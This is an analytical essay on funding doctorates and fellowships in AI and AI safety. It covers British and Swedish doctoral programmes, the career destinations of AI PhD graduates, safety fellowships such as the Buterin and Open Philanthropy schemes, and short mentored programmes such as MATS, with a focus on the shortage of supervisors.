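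A growing field can avoid most of the displacement seen in American mathematics. Suppose a field has 100 research posts, creates 10 new ones a year and loses nobody. It can give new posts to 10 graduates a year. If it trains 30, the other 20 must displace someone or leave, even though the field is growing by 10% a year. The funder therefore has to judge several years ahead whether graduates will arrive faster than new posts.

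Adding research posts does less to relieve a shortage of supervisors. An employer can create a post within months, but a person needs years of experience to supervise well, and new employers may hire experienced researchers away from the universities where they were training students. AI safety is adding posts quickly but has few senior people, so Waldinger's findings are a better guide to it than the Soviet case. Extra students are less likely to push others out of research, but more likely to have a supervisor with little time or experience.

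## Artificial intelligence: publicly funded doctorates and the pull of industry

People with new doctorates in artificial intelligence have much more choice of jobs than American mathematicians had in the 1990s, when they competed for a nearly fixed number of university posts. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (June 2025) reported that most could choose between universities, technology companies and finance. A funder of AI doctorates therefore has less reason to worry that graduates will be unemployed than that too few will stay in universities to supervise the next students.

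Britain and Sweden both have large doctoral programmes for AI as a whole. The British programme mainly pays for students, while the Swedish one also pays for professors.

### Britain's doctoral centres

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, gives training grants to Centres for Doctoral Training. Each centre admits a group of students every year and trains them together on a common theme. The first 16 AI centres, at 14 universities, opened to students in 2019. Times Higher Education reported that they would support 1,000 students over five years, with £100 million from UKRI, £78 million from companies such as Google and Rolls-Royce, and £23 million from the universities. That is about £200,000 a student, half of it public money.

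In October 2023 UKRI awarded £117 million to 12 centres at 16 universities. Their themes range from farming to trustworthy AI, and a few specialise in safety. The government added five more centres in March 2024 for £37 million. Michelle Donelan (2024), then the science secretary, told a House of Lords committee that the 17 centres would admit at least 230 students a year, or 13 to 14 each. UKRI planned five yearly intakes for the new round, starting in 2024–25, with each doctorate lasting four years. If all 17 centres follow this plan, they will train about 1,150 people at a public cost of £134,000 each, and the last students will finish around 2032. Companies and other partners promised another £102 million.

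UKRI planned the second round before it could know how the first had turned out, since a student who started a four-year doctorate in 2019 would finish in 2023. In July 2022, it invited representatives of the 16 centres to discuss what they had learned and what the next call for proposals should contain (UKRI, 2023). The representatives knew their students' needs well, but they also had a stake in another round.

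UKRI doesn't appear to have published completion rates or destinations for the AI centres since then. ART-AI, a centre for accountable and transparent AI, reports that its graduates have gone into both industry and academia, but the same is probably true of every AI doctoral programme. Donelan cited the 17 centres' more than 450 partners as evidence of demand. This shows that employers want the graduates, but not that the centres trained people who would otherwise have done something else.

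### Sweden's Wallenberg programme

The Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP) began in 2015 with SEK 1.8 billion and plans for 200 doctoral students and 16 new faculty members. It now has SEK 6.5 billion (roughly €600 million) to spend by 2031. According to Linköping University (2024), which hosts the programme, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation is giving SEK 5.1 billion of this, and universities and industry are providing the rest. The targets have grown to 600 PhDs and 80 recruited researchers.

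WASP's standard offer to a new faculty member is four years' salary, one or two doctoral places and two postdocs for two years each (WASP, 2025), so a recruit can start a research group immediately. By April 2025 WASP had recruited 75 researchers, whose packages would have covered 75 to 150 doctoral students. WASP was adding supervisors as well as students, as ARPA did with its materials laboratories.

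WASP looked for people working abroad so that it wouldn't just move professors around Sweden. That makes sense for a Swedish foundation, but a professor who moves from Zurich to Lund adds to the world's supervision capacity only if they can train more students in Lund than in Zurich.

Some of WASP's doctoral students work for companies such as Ericsson and Saab and divide their time between the company and a university. In December 2022 they made up 100 of the 409 active students, according to WASP (2023). The arrangement lets a professor train someone without persuading them to give up an industry job.

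By April 2025 WASP had admitted more than 740 students, and more than 180 had graduated. These figures don't give a completion rate, since most of the others were still studying. To reach 600 graduates by the end of 2031, WASP needs about 63 a year, somewhat more than the "almost one" a week that Linköping's vice-chancellor reported.

In April 2026 WASP published the destinations of 236 graduates. Industry employed 62% of them and academia 35%, and 72% were in Sweden. Only 26% of those in Sweden, or about 44 people, worked in academia, which is fewer than the 75 researchers WASP had recruited. About 40 more graduates were in academia abroad. Some of these are probably postdocs who will return, since WASP gives scholarships for postdoctoral work abroad.

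The 62% overstates how many students industry drew away from universities, because it includes some who already worked for companies when they started. If a quarter of the graduates were company employees at the start and all of them stayed in industry, then about half of the others went to industry.

These are WASP's own figures, and people in the programme wrote its ten-year report. Several of them write that particular research groups would not exist without WASP. That may be true, but Sweden would surely have trained some AI researchers in these years anyway, and WASP doesn't estimate how many.

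### How many new AI PhDs go to industry

The usual source of data for North America is the yearly Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association asks computing departments about their students and staff. The table uses the survey's figures for new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada, published in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The totals include graduates who took government jobs but leave out those who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation.

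| Year | To industry | To academia | Total | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 154 | 49% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 123 | 63% |
| 2019 | 180 | 65 | 249 | 72% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 362 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 388 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 442 | 65% |

In 2024, 65% of new AI PhDs went to industry, down from about 70% in 2023. People often cite the 70% figure, which Fortune gave for 2023. Companies were still hiring as many new PhDs as before, but there were 80 more graduates in 2024 than in 2022, and 66 of the extra jobs were in academia.

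Stanford HAI argues that this challenges the idea of a brain drain from universities. But an academic job may be a temporary postdoc, and the fall in industry's share may already have ended. The Computing Research Association found that industry's share of graduates in all branches of computing, at a fixed group of American departments, fell from 63% in 2022 to 55% in 2024 and then rose to 61% in 2025. If AI graduates followed the same pattern, the 65% figure for them is also out of date.

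The survey has large gaps. On average, 73% of US institutions respond, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), and the departments that responded in 2025 didn't know what had become of 28% of their US graduates. The federal government surveys graduates directly. NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans* reports that industry accounted for 63% of the 2024 computing graduates with a definite job, excluding postdocs. Among graduates with either a definite job or a postdoc, industry's share was about 47%. Of all graduates, 22% were still looking.

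None of these surveys shows how many of the people in industry do research. A graduate studying how neural networks learn and one improving a shopping site would both count as "industry".

### Professors who leave for companies

*Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) examines AI professors who left universities between 2004 and 2018. Students from the affected universities went on to found fewer AI start-ups, and those start-ups raised less money. The effect was significant when the departing professors had tenure, came from top universities or worked on deep learning, the method behind most recent AI.

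A struggling university might lose both its professors and its most enterprising students, without one loss causing the other. Gofman and Jin tested whether events in a city or university could explain their results and concluded that this was unlikely. They favour the explanation that students learned less about AI.

Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, a summary of an earlier draft, adds two details that support this. PhD students suffered most, and the harm was greatest when professors had left before the students enrolled. The second detail suggests that professors did not reduce start-ups mainly by taking their own students with them into companies, since the students who knew them should then have been affected most.

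Start-ups are a poor measure of research, however. A department could produce fewer founders but just as many researchers, or fewer of both. Waldinger's results for German mathematics are more direct evidence that students' research suffers when eminent professors leave, although they come from the 1930s and a subject that needs little equipment. The AI study also ends in 2018, before companies competed for researchers on today's scale.

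Recent figures suggest that few computing professors move to industry in any one year. In the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, moves to industry made up 7.5% of reported departures in 2025, compared with 39% for retirements and 38% for moves to other academic posts. The median department lost two people, so at that rate a typical department would lose someone to industry about once every seven years. The rate is probably higher in AI than in computing as a whole, and a count of departures excludes professors who keep their posts but spend most of the week at a company.

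Universities may lose more potential supervisors before they become professors. Departments filled 78% of their searches for assistant professors in 2025. Of the reasons given for unfilled posts of any kind, 46% were that candidates had turned down the offer and 21% were that the department had found nobody suitable. The survey doesn't show whether the candidates who declined chose companies or other universities.

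### How pay and computing power reduce supervision

High industry pay reduces the supply of supervisors by drawing away graduates who might have become professors and, later, some of those who did. The hypothetical field of 50 supervisors at the start of this account gained 4 a year from its own graduates and lost 2.5. If better offers from companies raise the yearly loss from 5% to 8%, the field loses 4 supervisors a year and stops growing. If companies also hire enough graduates that only 2.5 a year become supervisors, the field shrinks by 1.5 a year, even though it awards as many doctorates as before.

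Paying for more doctoral places does little about either loss. A larger stipend may persuade someone to start a doctorate, but it ends when the student graduates, just as the difference in pay becomes largest. WASP's packages are better timed because they start when someone becomes an independent researcher, but they cover only four years of salary, after which the university has to pay.

Access to computing power is another reason for researchers to leave universities. The largest AI models cost far more to train than a university group can afford, and according to United Nations University, over 90% of the notable models of 2025 came from industry. Developers no longer disclose the training code, the amount of data or the model's size for several of the most expensive models. A professor who wants to study how such a model behaves during training may have to join the company training it,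 even if the salary isn't a draw.

A funder can partly make up for universities' disadvantage in computing power by buying equipment. The Wallenberg foundation paid for a supercomputer, Berzelius, to support WASP's research. ARPA's shared electron microscopes served a similar purpose in 1962, but the laboratories using them did not have to keep up with the spending of the world's richest companies. Plenty of AI research, including mathematical theory and experiments on small models, needs much less computing power, so the disadvantage depends on the question a group is studying.

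### Is a researcher in a company lost to the field?

Many AI researchers would object to calling any of this a loss. People in industry publish papers, take doctoral students as interns and hire graduates, and companies have made many of the field's main advances. Economists quoted by the Association of American Universities say that university research makes companies more productive partly by training researchers who move to industry. Swedish companies also took part in WASP's research, and a quarter of the programme's publications from 2016 to 2023 had a co-author from industry.

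Companies also pay for training. The partners of the 12 British centres chosen in 2023 are funding more than 300 students. Like Denmark's expansion, both programmes set out to supply employers with graduates, so a graduate who joins Ericsson or Google is a success by the programmes' own standards.

The objection is right about research output but weaker about training. A researcher who moves to a company laboratory may produce more, thanks to better equipment and no teaching. But company interns are usually students already enrolled at a university, who return to a professor to finish their degrees. A company that hires both the professor and the best graduates depends on others to train its future staff. It has little reason to hire fewer of them, because any extra graduates a university produced as a result could just as easily go to a competitor.

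The benefit to other researchers also depends on how much companies publish. As companies disclose less about their largest models, more of what their researchers learn stays inside those companies. A field can then gain researchers while outsiders, including new doctoral students, have less to learn from.

People seldom move back from industry into posts that involve supervising doctoral students. In 2025, 13% of the new faculty hired by American and Canadian computing departments came from industry, but most of those from industry took teaching or other posts off the tenure track. New assistant professors came mainly from postdocs and other universities.

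### University departments in 2025 and 2026

American computing departments have grown since 2020 but have recently started to shrink. At departments that reported every year, the number of assistant professors was 20% higher in 2025 than in 2020, while the number of full professors had hardly changed. Between 2024 and 2025, faculty numbers fell in all three tenure-track ranks for the first time in that period, including by 6.6% for assistant professors and 5.4% for full professors. Departments still expected to have about 11.5% more assistant professors a year later, but this depends on candidates accepting offers and on budgets that have become less certain.

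The number of new computer science doctoral students is falling as well. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports a 15% drop from a year earlier, even though the number of doctorates awarded reached a record. Most of those graduates started during the large intakes of 2020 to 2022, so the number of doctorates awarded will probably start to fall within a few years.

Applications for computing doctorates at the same departments rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025, so a lack of interest doesn't explain the smaller intake. Some of that 78% increase may come from people applying to more places, as physicists did when jobs became scarce in 1970, but it is still a large rise. With so many applicants and fewer professors, a funder that paid for more American doctoral places in AI would fill them easily but have a harder time finding supervisors.

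## AI safety: doctoral fellowships since 2018

Funders who want more doctorates in AI safety depend on the same computing departments, and the same shrinking number of professors, as the rest of AI. Their programmes have been small so far. Three private funders have awarded doctoral fellowships to about 80 people since 2018, and two British centres planned to train about 125 students between them. By comparison, ARPA's materials laboratories had 2,400 graduate students in a single year.

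### The main schemes

| Scheme | Years of entry | What it pays for | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship | 2018–2022 | Doctoral support over five years | 40 or 41 |
| Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship | 2022–2025 | Five years' tuition, up to $40,000 a year to live on, $10,000 for research costs | 15 |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship | 2025 onwards | At first tuition and up to $40,000 a year, now mainly research budgets | 30 so far |
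| Safe and Trusted AI (King's College London and Imperial) | 2019–2023 | Four-year doctoral places | About 65 planned |
| SAINTS (York) | 2024–2028 | Fees and a stipend for four years | 60 planned |

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, started first, picking seven machine-learning students from more than 180 applicants (*Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2018). It looked for people who wanted to make the long-term effects of AI central to their research, but let them decide which research would help. It also planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year, because it wanted to build a community as well as pay for individual doctorates.

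Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship had 397 applicants for about five places in 2021 (*Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2021). Its partner foundation, Good Ventures, reports five fellows and $1.3 million for that year. Open Philanthropy's own page reports four fellows and $1 million, but names five people. The five classes in Open Philanthropy's grants database cost about $8.7 million in total, or a little under $220,000 a fellow. The database has no class after 2022.

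The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, named its fellowship after the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin. FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists eight fellows in the class of 2022, three in 2023, and two each in 2024 and 2025. FLI's aim is narrower than Open Philanthropy's was. It funds research on preventing catastrophes that would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential, such as extinction. Work on smaller harms, or on making AI more capable, qualifies only if it is part of a coherent plan for reducing that risk.

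The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on how AI systems and people can cooperate. Its first call for PhD fellows offered up to $40,000 a year plus tuition, according to *Apply to the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship by October 14th*, and the foundation chose 16 fellows from 177 applicants. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists another 14, chosen from 240 applicants. All 14 get budgets for computing and conferences, but only those ranked in the top 1% of applicants, possibly only two or three people, get money to live on. The call for 2027, open until 20 December 2026, mentions no living stipend. The fellowship has changed from paying for doctoral places to adding money to places that others pay for.

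The two British centres are part of UKRI's doctoral programme in AI. The centre at King's and Imperial planned to admit about 65 students over five years, according to *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (King's College London, 2019). It specialised in symbolic AI, in which programmers represent knowledge explicitly so that they can check a system's reasoning. York's centre, SAINTS, admits about 12 students a year from subjects including computer science, law, philosophy and sociology. Its first students started in September 2024, so none will complete a four-year doctorate before 2028.

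### What became of the first Buterin fellows

None of these funders appears to have published a study of what its students did afterwards. The eight Buterin fellows of 2022 have had more time to finish than later classes, and employers' and programmes' web pages show where four of them went.

| Fellow | Doctoral university | Latest post found | Finished the PhD? | Still in AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
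| Stephen Casper | MIT | Assistant professor, Harvard Kennedy School | Yes | Yes |
| Zhijing Jin | ETH Zurich and Max Planck Institute | Assistant professor, University of Toronto | Presumably | Yes |
| Erik Jenner | UC Berkeley | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Unclear | Yes |
| Johannes Treutlein | UC Berkeley | Alignment researcher, Anthropic | Unclear | Yes |
| Usman Anwar, Xin Cynthia Chen, Erik Jones, Alexander Pan | Cambridge, ETH Zurich, UC Berkeley, UC Berkeley | None found | Unknown | Unknown |

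Casper completed a doctorate at MIT, according to Harvard Kennedy School. He works on AI safeguards and governance and leads a research group at MATS, a short mentored programme for people entering AI safety. Jin's laboratory in Toronto publishes on the safety of language models.

Jenner joined Google DeepMind's safety team in February 2025, according to MATS's *Erik Jenner*, and has mentored more than a dozen people through MATS and other programmes. Treutlein has been at Anthropic since 2024, according to MATS's *Johannes Treutlein*. He was due to start at Berkeley only about two years earlier, so he may have left without the degree.

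All four still do safety research, so retention is between 50% and 100%, depending on how many of the other four have stayed in the field. It is probably towards the upper end, since someone who started a five-year doctorate in 2022 would still be a student. But people with prominent jobs are the easiest to find, and FLI's list, which still gives Casper's university as MIT, is a poor guide to the rest.

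Two of the eight FLI fellows became professors, which would be a remarkable result for supervision capacity if a larger group could match it. In the Swedish programme WASP, only about a third of graduates went into academia in any role. But eight fellows are too few for a proper comparison, and FLI chose them from a very strong group of applicants.

STAI CDT's *Theses* listed ten graduates of the centre at King's and Imperial in early 2026. If the centre met its planned intake, 30 to 40 students had started by 2021 and were due to finish by autumn 2025. These figures don't give a reliable completion rate, because the list may be incomplete and the students spent a couple of years online during the pandemic. The centre has reported individual careers, such as Richard Willis's move to a postdoc funded by the UK AI Security Institute (STAI CDT, *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral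 role*, 2025), but no overall figures.

Whether these graduates count as AI safety researchers also depends on the definition. STAI CDT's *Training the next generation of experts* defines a system as safe if there is some assurance that it behaves correctly. Francis Rhys Ward's thesis on deception by AI agents addresses a central problem in alignment research. Other theses, such as one on making social media algorithms more transparent, are useful but less directly related to preventing serious harm by advanced AI. Most of the ten theses would probably not qualify under FLI's definition.

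### The Buterin fellowship's pledge and pause

In its most recent round, FLI asked anyone accepting a fellowship to pledge half their gross pay to charity if, within two years of finishing, they take a job at a company that is racing to build AI at or above human level and not pushing for strong binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies, and the pledge also covers jobs on their safety teams. FLI considers taking such a job a net negative for humanity and wants a research community without financial conflicts of interest.

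Jenner and Treutlein both work at companies on this list, although the fellowship terms may have been different when they accepted. They are successes by the usual measure of retention but may be losses by FLI's, so FLI and another funder could disagree about whether the programme had worked.

The pledge may also affect supervision by narrowing the pay gap between companies and universities. If a company offers a new graduate $400,000 a year and a university offers $150,000, giving away half the company salary reduces the gap before tax from $250,000 to $50,000. The pledge costs FLI nothing and applies when many potential professors leave academia. But it lapses after two years and may put off strong applicants who want to keep the option of working on a company's safety team.

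In 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) stopped taking applications for its doctoral, postdoctoral and AI governance fellowships, and it has given no date for reopening them. Its announcement, *Fellowships*, describes this as "a pause to reflect on the program and reassess its direction for the future" but does not say what prompted the reassessment. In the same announcement, FLI praises the fellows' "deep and lasting impact" without giving figures.

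York is the only one of the five programmes now advertising full support for new students. Open Philanthropy's scheme has no recent classes, and the King's and Imperial centre has completed its planned intakes. York's stipend is £20,780 a year, and its next competition will open in November or December 2026, according to the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*. King's College London says it has started a successor programme that brings in law and the humanities.

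### Would the fellows have worked on AI safety anyway?

Of the 31 fellows Open Philanthropy named in the classes of 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2022, 25 had already started their doctorates before it funded them. One of them, Adam Gleave, was in his fifth year. The fellowship cannot have led these 25 to begin a doctorate, although it may have given them more freedom during it.

In 2022, Open Philanthropy and FLI awarded fellowships to five of the same people and split the cost equally. Both schemes chose students whom good universities had already admitted. If either funder had dropped out, the other would probably have paid in full, so the second funder's money mainly reduced what the first had to spend on these five. That could still have helped the field if the first funder spent the savings on someone else.

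The Cooperative AI Foundation has had similar overlaps. At least 21 of its 30 fellows described themselves as PhD students when it announced their awards, and one already held an NSF graduate fellowship. The overlap matters less now because the foundation mostly pays for things a doctoral place may not cover, such as computing.

FLI's rules only partly address additionality. Existing students qualify if they "would not otherwise have funding" to work on existential safety. A student with an assistantship on medical imaging could pass this test, because the assistantship pays for a different subject. New students need only plan to work on AI existential safety, even if several universities would have paid them to do so.

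Several fellows were interested in safety before their fellowships. When Casper received his award, he was already in an alignment research group at MIT and had worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to Future of Life Institute's *Stephen Casper*. Chen and Jenner had worked at the same centre before their doctorates. This earlier work makes a large change of topic unlikely, but it does not show that they would have stayed on the subject without a fellowship, since a supervisor's grant might have led them to something else.

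Open Philanthropy's fellowship had more scope to change what its earlier classes worked on. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) describes Aidan Gomez as working on ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, which by itself is research on making AI more capable. The fellowship might have turned someone like him towards safety. Smitha Milli, in the same class, was already working on safety, studying how machines can learn the values of people who behave irrationally.

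A funder that picks committed students will nearly always report better retention than one that doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one funder supports ten committed students and all ten go on to work on safety, but nine would have done so anyway. Another funder supports ten students with no particular interest in safety and persuades three of them to work on it. The second funder has added three researchers and the first only one, even though their retention rates are 30% and 100%. The second funder may also have paid for seven doctorates on unrelated subjects, or on making AI more powerful.

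Nobody appears to have tested which of these cases is closer to the truth. Open Philanthropy could do so with its own records. If it ranked the 397 applicants of 2021, it could compare the topics and jobs of the five winners with those of the 20 or so closest runners-up, and do the same for the other years. All the classes combined would include only about 40 winners, so the comparison could detect a large effect but not a small one.

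NSF's fellowships had only a small effect on whether strong students finished their doctorates. A safety fellowship is more likely to change what students study than whether they finish, since it should take less money to redirect new students than established scientists.

A fellowship may also free an assistantship for another student, but that student will work on whatever the professor's grant covers, and most professors' grants don't cover AI safety.

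### Finding a supervisor

There is no official count of academics who can supervise a doctorate in AI safety, but fellows' biographies give a rough idea. Fellows in the four Open Philanthropy classes mentioned above and both Cooperative AI classes named about 50 different doctoral supervisors.

This leaves out most supervisors at the British centres and anyone whose safety students have other funding. It also includes many people who mainly work on other topics. Jure Leskovec at Stanford, for example, co-supervised a fellow interested in graph neural networks and machine reasoning.

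The hypothetical field at the start of this account also had 50 supervisors, each with four students, and produced 32 graduates a year. If the 50 real supervisors had as many students and gave a quarter of their places to safety, they would have about 50 safety students at a time. With the same completion rate and length of doctorate, they would produce 8 safety graduates a year. The true number could be several times higher or lower.

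The students are also concentrated in a few universities (six of the 15 Buterin fellows were at Berkeley), so a few departures could affect much of the field. Some potential supervisors have already cut back on new students. In *Advising and Admissions*, a professor at New York University who also has a role at Anthropic told applicants not to expect a place for 2023–24 or 2024–25 and suggested they approach colleagues.

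Researchers disagree about how far the remaining supervisors would support unusual work. FLI keeps a public list of academics interested in existential safety, and its fellowship has required an adviser to confirm that they support the student's research on the subject. Critics point out that professors have a strong incentive to agree, since the student comes with five years of funding. One critic who knew a little about roughly a dozen of the listed professors guessed that only one or two of them would happily let a student explore a new approach to alignment without a clear method or a likely publication.

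Defenders of the fellowships argue that guaranteed money makes students less dependent on their supervisors. Fellows don't lose their stipends if their supervisors lose interest, and they can spend time with safety researchers in Berkeley, Boston or London. But a supervisor's attention matters as much as the stipend, and professors tend to give more attention to projects they care about.

The guess about one or two professors is weak evidence because it comes from one person with slight knowledge of a dozen people. It also concerns theoretical work that has few accepted standards. Casper and Jenner probably had less trouble, because they worked on testing and monitoring AI systems, and ordinary machine-learning conferences publish that kind of research. FLI could settle much of the argument by asking its 15 fellows whether they had to change their plans to suit a supervisor.

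Students at York have less freedom from the start. According to the University of York's *SAINTS CDT*, they settle on a project with their supervisors after receiving an offer, rather than proposing one when they apply, and take account of the team's approach and the available data. This makes the supervisor more likely to know the subject and the student less likely to try something the department has never considered.

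### The argument over doing a PhD

Adam Gleave, the fifth-year student in Open Philanthropy's last class, later argued that people entering AI safety undervalue PhDs. His argument is about research leads, the people who come up with research ideas, choose among them and decide what to do with the results. He thinks one of the field's main shortages is of such people. He did not recommend a PhD to everyone, and thinks that someone who wants to become an excellent research engineer, for example, will learn faster in a good company team.

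Gleave's main reason is feedback. Testing an idea may take six months, so someone working alone can test about ten ideas in five years. A good supervisor can often tell in one meeting whether an idea is promising, and explain why. A student who brings one idea a week could hear about 250 such judgements over the same five years. These judgements are less reliable than experiments, but the student gradually learns to predict them, and then to notice when the supervisor is wrong.

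He also thinks a PhD has better incentives than most jobs. A supervisor's reputation depends partly on the student's success, and a student with a relaxed supervisor can spend three to five years on almost any topic. Independent researchers have that freedom but usually no mentor. Junior staff at companies and non-profits often have mentors but mostly carry out other people's plans.

Gleave accepts that a doctorate does little to teach students whether their research matters for safety, because universities reward publications. He recommends reading groups, workshops and internships to fill this gap. He also accepts that many students suffer from poor mental health and that some supervisors are bad. He would choose an engineering job at a leading safety non-profit over a doctorate at a weak university where nobody works on safety.

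People who replied to his essay disagreed about several of these points. One argued that many PhDs teach bad methods, reward obscure writing and sometimes encourage fraud, so almost any other job would be better preparation than a doctorate with a bad adviser. Gleave answered that even an ordinary doctorate teaches students simple habits, such as comparing a result with a baseline and repeating an experiment to see how much the results vary. He said people without a PhD or close mentoring often skipped these steps in safety research.

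A former doctoral student in cognitive psychology thought that students spent less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes. If that is typical, a five-year doctorate includes less than three weeks of the training that Gleave values most. This is one person's impression of a different subject, but it shows how much Gleave's argument depends on the supervisor.

Another respondent accepted that only universities could produce good researchers in large numbers, but worried that academics willing to supervise safety students were "evaporating into industry positions". A third expected companies to train many more alignment researchers than universities would. OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without doctorates. One OpenAI researcher with no undergraduate degree described getting regular advice from a manager and colleagues, but warned that this was an unusual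 case.

Companies can probably train more people than universities can, since they have more money and computing power and a growing share of the experienced researchers. It is less clear whether they train people to lead research. Gleave observed that most research leads at companies seem to have PhDs. This is weaker evidence for doctoral training than it appears, because companies used to prefer PhDs when hiring for research posts, and universities had already selected the students most likely to succeed. Gleave also observed that students with poor supervisors mostly turned out well, but conceded that the admission process might explain much of this.

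The careers of the Buterin fellows also leave it unclear whether funding doctoral places builds research capacity. Casper and Jin became professors, which would have been very difficult without a doctorate. Treutlein had co-authored research through MATS before he began his PhD, and was working on alignment at Anthropic within about two years of the fellowship.

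## AI safety: short mentored fellowships, scarce supervisors and the time a doctorate takes

Private funders have awarded about 80 doctoral fellowships in AI safety since 2018, but short programmes now train far more people than that every year. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published writing on hiring by people in the field, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. The number of newcomers is somewhat smaller, because some people complete more than one fellowship.

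### Three months with a mentor

MATS, the largest of these programmes, planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, applicants choose broad research areas and then apply to particular mentors, much as they would apply to PhD supervisors. About 2,200 people applied, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the programme's records. A language model filtered out the weakest applications and graded the rest, and mentors then ranked the applicants who had chosen them.

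MATS fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan the work and get past obstacles. In one large group of projects, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and other organisations propose ideas, and fellows spend about a week trying some out before they choose. According to MATS, about 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, so most spend at least eight months in the programme.

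A mentor in a short fellowship can take on many more people than a professor can. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, whereas the average American engineering professor produces about eight PhD graduates in a 20-year career. But a fellow who meets a mentor weekly for 12 weeks has 12 chances to hear an expert's judgement, compared with about 250 in the five-year doctorate that Gleave described. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. Fellows generally got less from mentors who had little time or experience, as Waldinger's results for German doctoral students would suggest.

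AI companies run similar programmes. Fellows at Anthropic discovered that one model can pass a preference for owls to another through lists of numbers. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial summary, puts the pay at $3,850 a week for four months and reports that over 40% of the first group joined the company full-time. A doctoral student on $40,000 a year gets about $770 a week. Someone with both offers would give up a lot of money by choosing the doctorate, so the growth of short programmes may be drawing people away from PhDs.

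### How many fellows stay in the field

In an appeal for donations, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10% have founded organisations or teams. Work on AI safety can include policy or management, so the share doing research may be lower.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay's analysis of more than 600 alumni of several programmes, also gave a figure of about 80%. Clay used AI tools and his own judgement to decide who counted, and warned that the result is a rough guide. He could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who had left the field had less reason to mention it.

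*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that the true share for all such programmes is unlikely to be much above 80% and could well be lower. MATS is prestigious, which helps its alumni find jobs. Shorter or remote programmes may do less for their fellows, and some admit people who are less committed to the subject.

The job market has also become more crowded. MATS had 446 alumni after three and a half years, and more than four times that many people now finish fellowships across the field in a single year. The 80% figure is for people who had far fewer competitors when they started looking for work.

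MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies, probably from the more successful ones. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Much of the benefit therefore came from being easier to hire. This helps the fellows, but if employers have a limited number of posts, some of the jobs fellows get this way would otherwise have gone to other applicants.

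### Employers want people who need little supervision

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Their main complaint was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. An organisation with money for five new researchers may have nobody with time to train them, so it looks for people who can work almost alone from the start. A few larger organisations had enough supervisors but no permission to create posts. When choosing whom to hire, managers relied most on having worked with a candidate or on the word of a colleague they trusted.

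MATS has a stake in these findings. Its report on the interviews describes fellowships as crucial for hiring and ends by inviting donations, and Kidd wants to start a residency of one to two years for senior researchers, which would meet the need that the interviews identified. Still, the answers are not very flattering to its main programme, since they imply that the field already has plenty of promising juniors. Some employers also said that a three-month project was often too short to show whether someone could do good research without close supervision. The report presents its findings as impressions from conversations and does not count how many people expressed each view.

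*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion but relies heavily on MATS's material, so it is not much of an independent check. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), a better check, counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Of these, 46% had senior titles and only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people at the start of their careers. The count leaves out the big AI companies and unadvertised jobs, so four is far below the real number of such openings. The balance between senior and junior jobs is more informative, although some of the senior titles were for managers.

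Each short fellowship takes some of a mentor's time, and the fellow then needs a supervisor in their next job. A funder that doubles the number of fellowships could therefore run short of mentors and supervisors, much as it could by doubling the number of doctoral places, but sooner.

### What drew people into the field

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) surveyed people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on preventing global catastrophes. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the team that ran the surveys, reports the 2023 results. Respondents had to name the four most important influences on their careers without a list to choose from.

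| Influence | Share of 329 respondents |
|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4% |
| MATS | 2% |

Overall, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation the team was funding. But they knew who was asking, and the team had found some of them through organisations of the kind it funds. It also surveyed few people who had considered the field and chosen something else. MATS was still new during the period the answers mostly cover, so its 2% is a poor guide to its influence today.

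No doctoral programme is among the common answers. This is only weak evidence against paying for doctorates, because a student already committed to AI safety can learn a lot from a PhD without changing direction. But it suggests that a student society or a conference can bring people into the field at a small fraction of the cost of a doctoral place.

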